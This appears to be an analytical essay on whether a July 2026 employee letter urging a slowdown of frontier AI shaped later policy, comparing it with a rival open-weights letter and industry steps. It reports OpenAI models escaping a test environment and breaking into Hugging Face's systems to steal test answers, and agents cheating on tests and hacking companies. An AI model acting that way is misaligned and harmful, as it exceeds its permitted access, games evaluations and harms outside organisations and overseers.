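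Which of them is right depends on how much one company can reduce the danger. Suppose a company would lose 10 by stopping alone and 100 in a catastrophe. If stopping lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, it saves 5 on average, so the company keeps going. If stopping lowers the chance by 15 points, for example because some rivals also stop, the company should stop even without an agreement. Irving accepted that his conclusion depended on how dangerous the situation was. thezvi didn't yet agree with him, but was less confident in that position than two weeks earlier.

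A reader of thezvi's newsletter argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on the signers' own managers, as the OpenAI employees' letter did in November 2023. The board reinstated Altman within days. Nearly all employees had signed, they made one specific demand, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so their threat to leave was credible. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and employees' shares were at risk, so even this success wasn't due to public agreement alone.

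The July signers had none of these advantages in dealing with the US government. The reader thought the government was unlikely to give an international body any control over such an important technology, and compared the signers to the physicists who had little influence when they opposed nuclear weapons, even though they had built them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. In this reader's experience, policymakers know they don't know what matters, and a credible public statement helps them justify doing more. A letter could help officials who already want to act while doing little to persuade the rest.

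### The rival letter

Four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, a group of companies led by Microsoft published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Open-weight models are AI systems that anyone can download, run and modify. Willison counted 235 companies and other organisations among the signers, including Nvidia and Amazon.

They argued that relying on a few closed models is dangerous because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. With open models, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Willison thought the letter was meant to discourage the government from restricting open models in the name of safety.

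Someone could consistently support both letters, since they might want open models now and a way to slow automated research later. In practice the letters conflict, because nobody can recall a powerful model's weights once a company has released them, and a slowdown among a few companies would be harder to enforce if outsiders could keep improving a released model. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the two sides as having competing theories of danger. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fear that a few companies or governments will control AI, while Amodei and the pacing letter's supporters fear that dangerous abilities will spread too fast to contain.

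OpenAI supported both letters. Meta had backed the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist signed the pacing letter on the same day Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of wide access. Anthropic didn't sign the open-weights letter. Three days after it came out, Amodei responded by calling for mandatory safety testing of powerful models, though he said Anthropic had never advocated banning open ones.

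A politician who saw only one of these letters might think the industry had made up its mind, but one who saw both would learn that each position had powerful supporters, which is a weaker reason to act. The totals don't help to decide between the positions, since 235 organisations and 1,324 individuals aren't comparable. Supporters of any cause can organise a letter, so campaigners who publicise their agreement should expect opponents to do the same.

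### Why July 2026?

A letter can look influential because it appears just as people are changing their minds for other reasons. A lot had happened in the months before this one:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June, it called for a coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that its AI now wrote more than 80% of its code.
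- On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a new body to test the most advanced models before release.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

The last of these events seems to have affected Altman directly. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had led OpenAI to pause some of its own training. In a podcast released on the day of the letter, he said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. The letter can't have caused OpenAI's pause, because he was describing a pause that the breach had already prompted.

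The breach probably added signatures as well. OpenAI disclosed it only a week before the letter came out, and the organisers may have started earlier, since a week is a short time to agree on wording and collect over a thousand names from rival companies. But an employee who was unsure about signing could easily have found the request more reasonable after reading about Hugging Face. In that case, the breach lengthened the list of names and also caused some of the later policy changes, so the two would appear together even if the list had no effect.

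### From August to December

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the leading companies to set up a pacing framework immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) say the companies should negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify it. This is close to Schulman's wish that companies would start before the government did.

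The legislators refer to efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase they probably picked up from the July letter, though they don't mention the letter itself. The reasons they give are reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They may have come to support the policy because of these incidents and taken its name from the letter.

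On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Auditors could eventually help verify a slowdown, but none of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI.

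The list of companies in the accord is also weak evidence of the letter's influence. In July, thezvi had noted that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, was conspicuously missing from the signers' employers, and Nvidia's chief executive had promoted the rival letter, yet both companies joined the accord. The administration also had a more recent reason to act, since Coxon's resignation had drawn a great deal of attention three weeks earlier.

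The clearest steps towards pacing came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would continue smaller-scale research, but would hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

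Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals keep training, but the estimate comes from a model and nobody can check it directly. The delay might be worth more as a signal, because it requires a sacrifice that signing the July letter did not.

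On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

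Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter, and they disagreed about the kind of tool it asked for. They had gone further than the letter, since a company can test a proposed measure and find its faults, but they hadn't yet agreed on when each company should stop. A measure that companies can manipulate would also make it hard to tell whether a rival had stayed within the limit.

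The letter may well have contributed to these steps, which followed it, used its language and involved some of the same people. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for ways to slow down in June, and both had since found their models breaking into other companies' systems. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the letter influenced Anthropic, and who would have expected a training delay 70% of the time with that influence and 60% without it, should raise their estimate to only 54% after the delay.

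Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Records of the meetings where leaders decided on the delay might show whether they relied on the July signatures to judge what their rivals would do. Interviews with employees who didn't sign could also help, particularly if someone had asked them before July how many of their colleagues wanted a slowdown.
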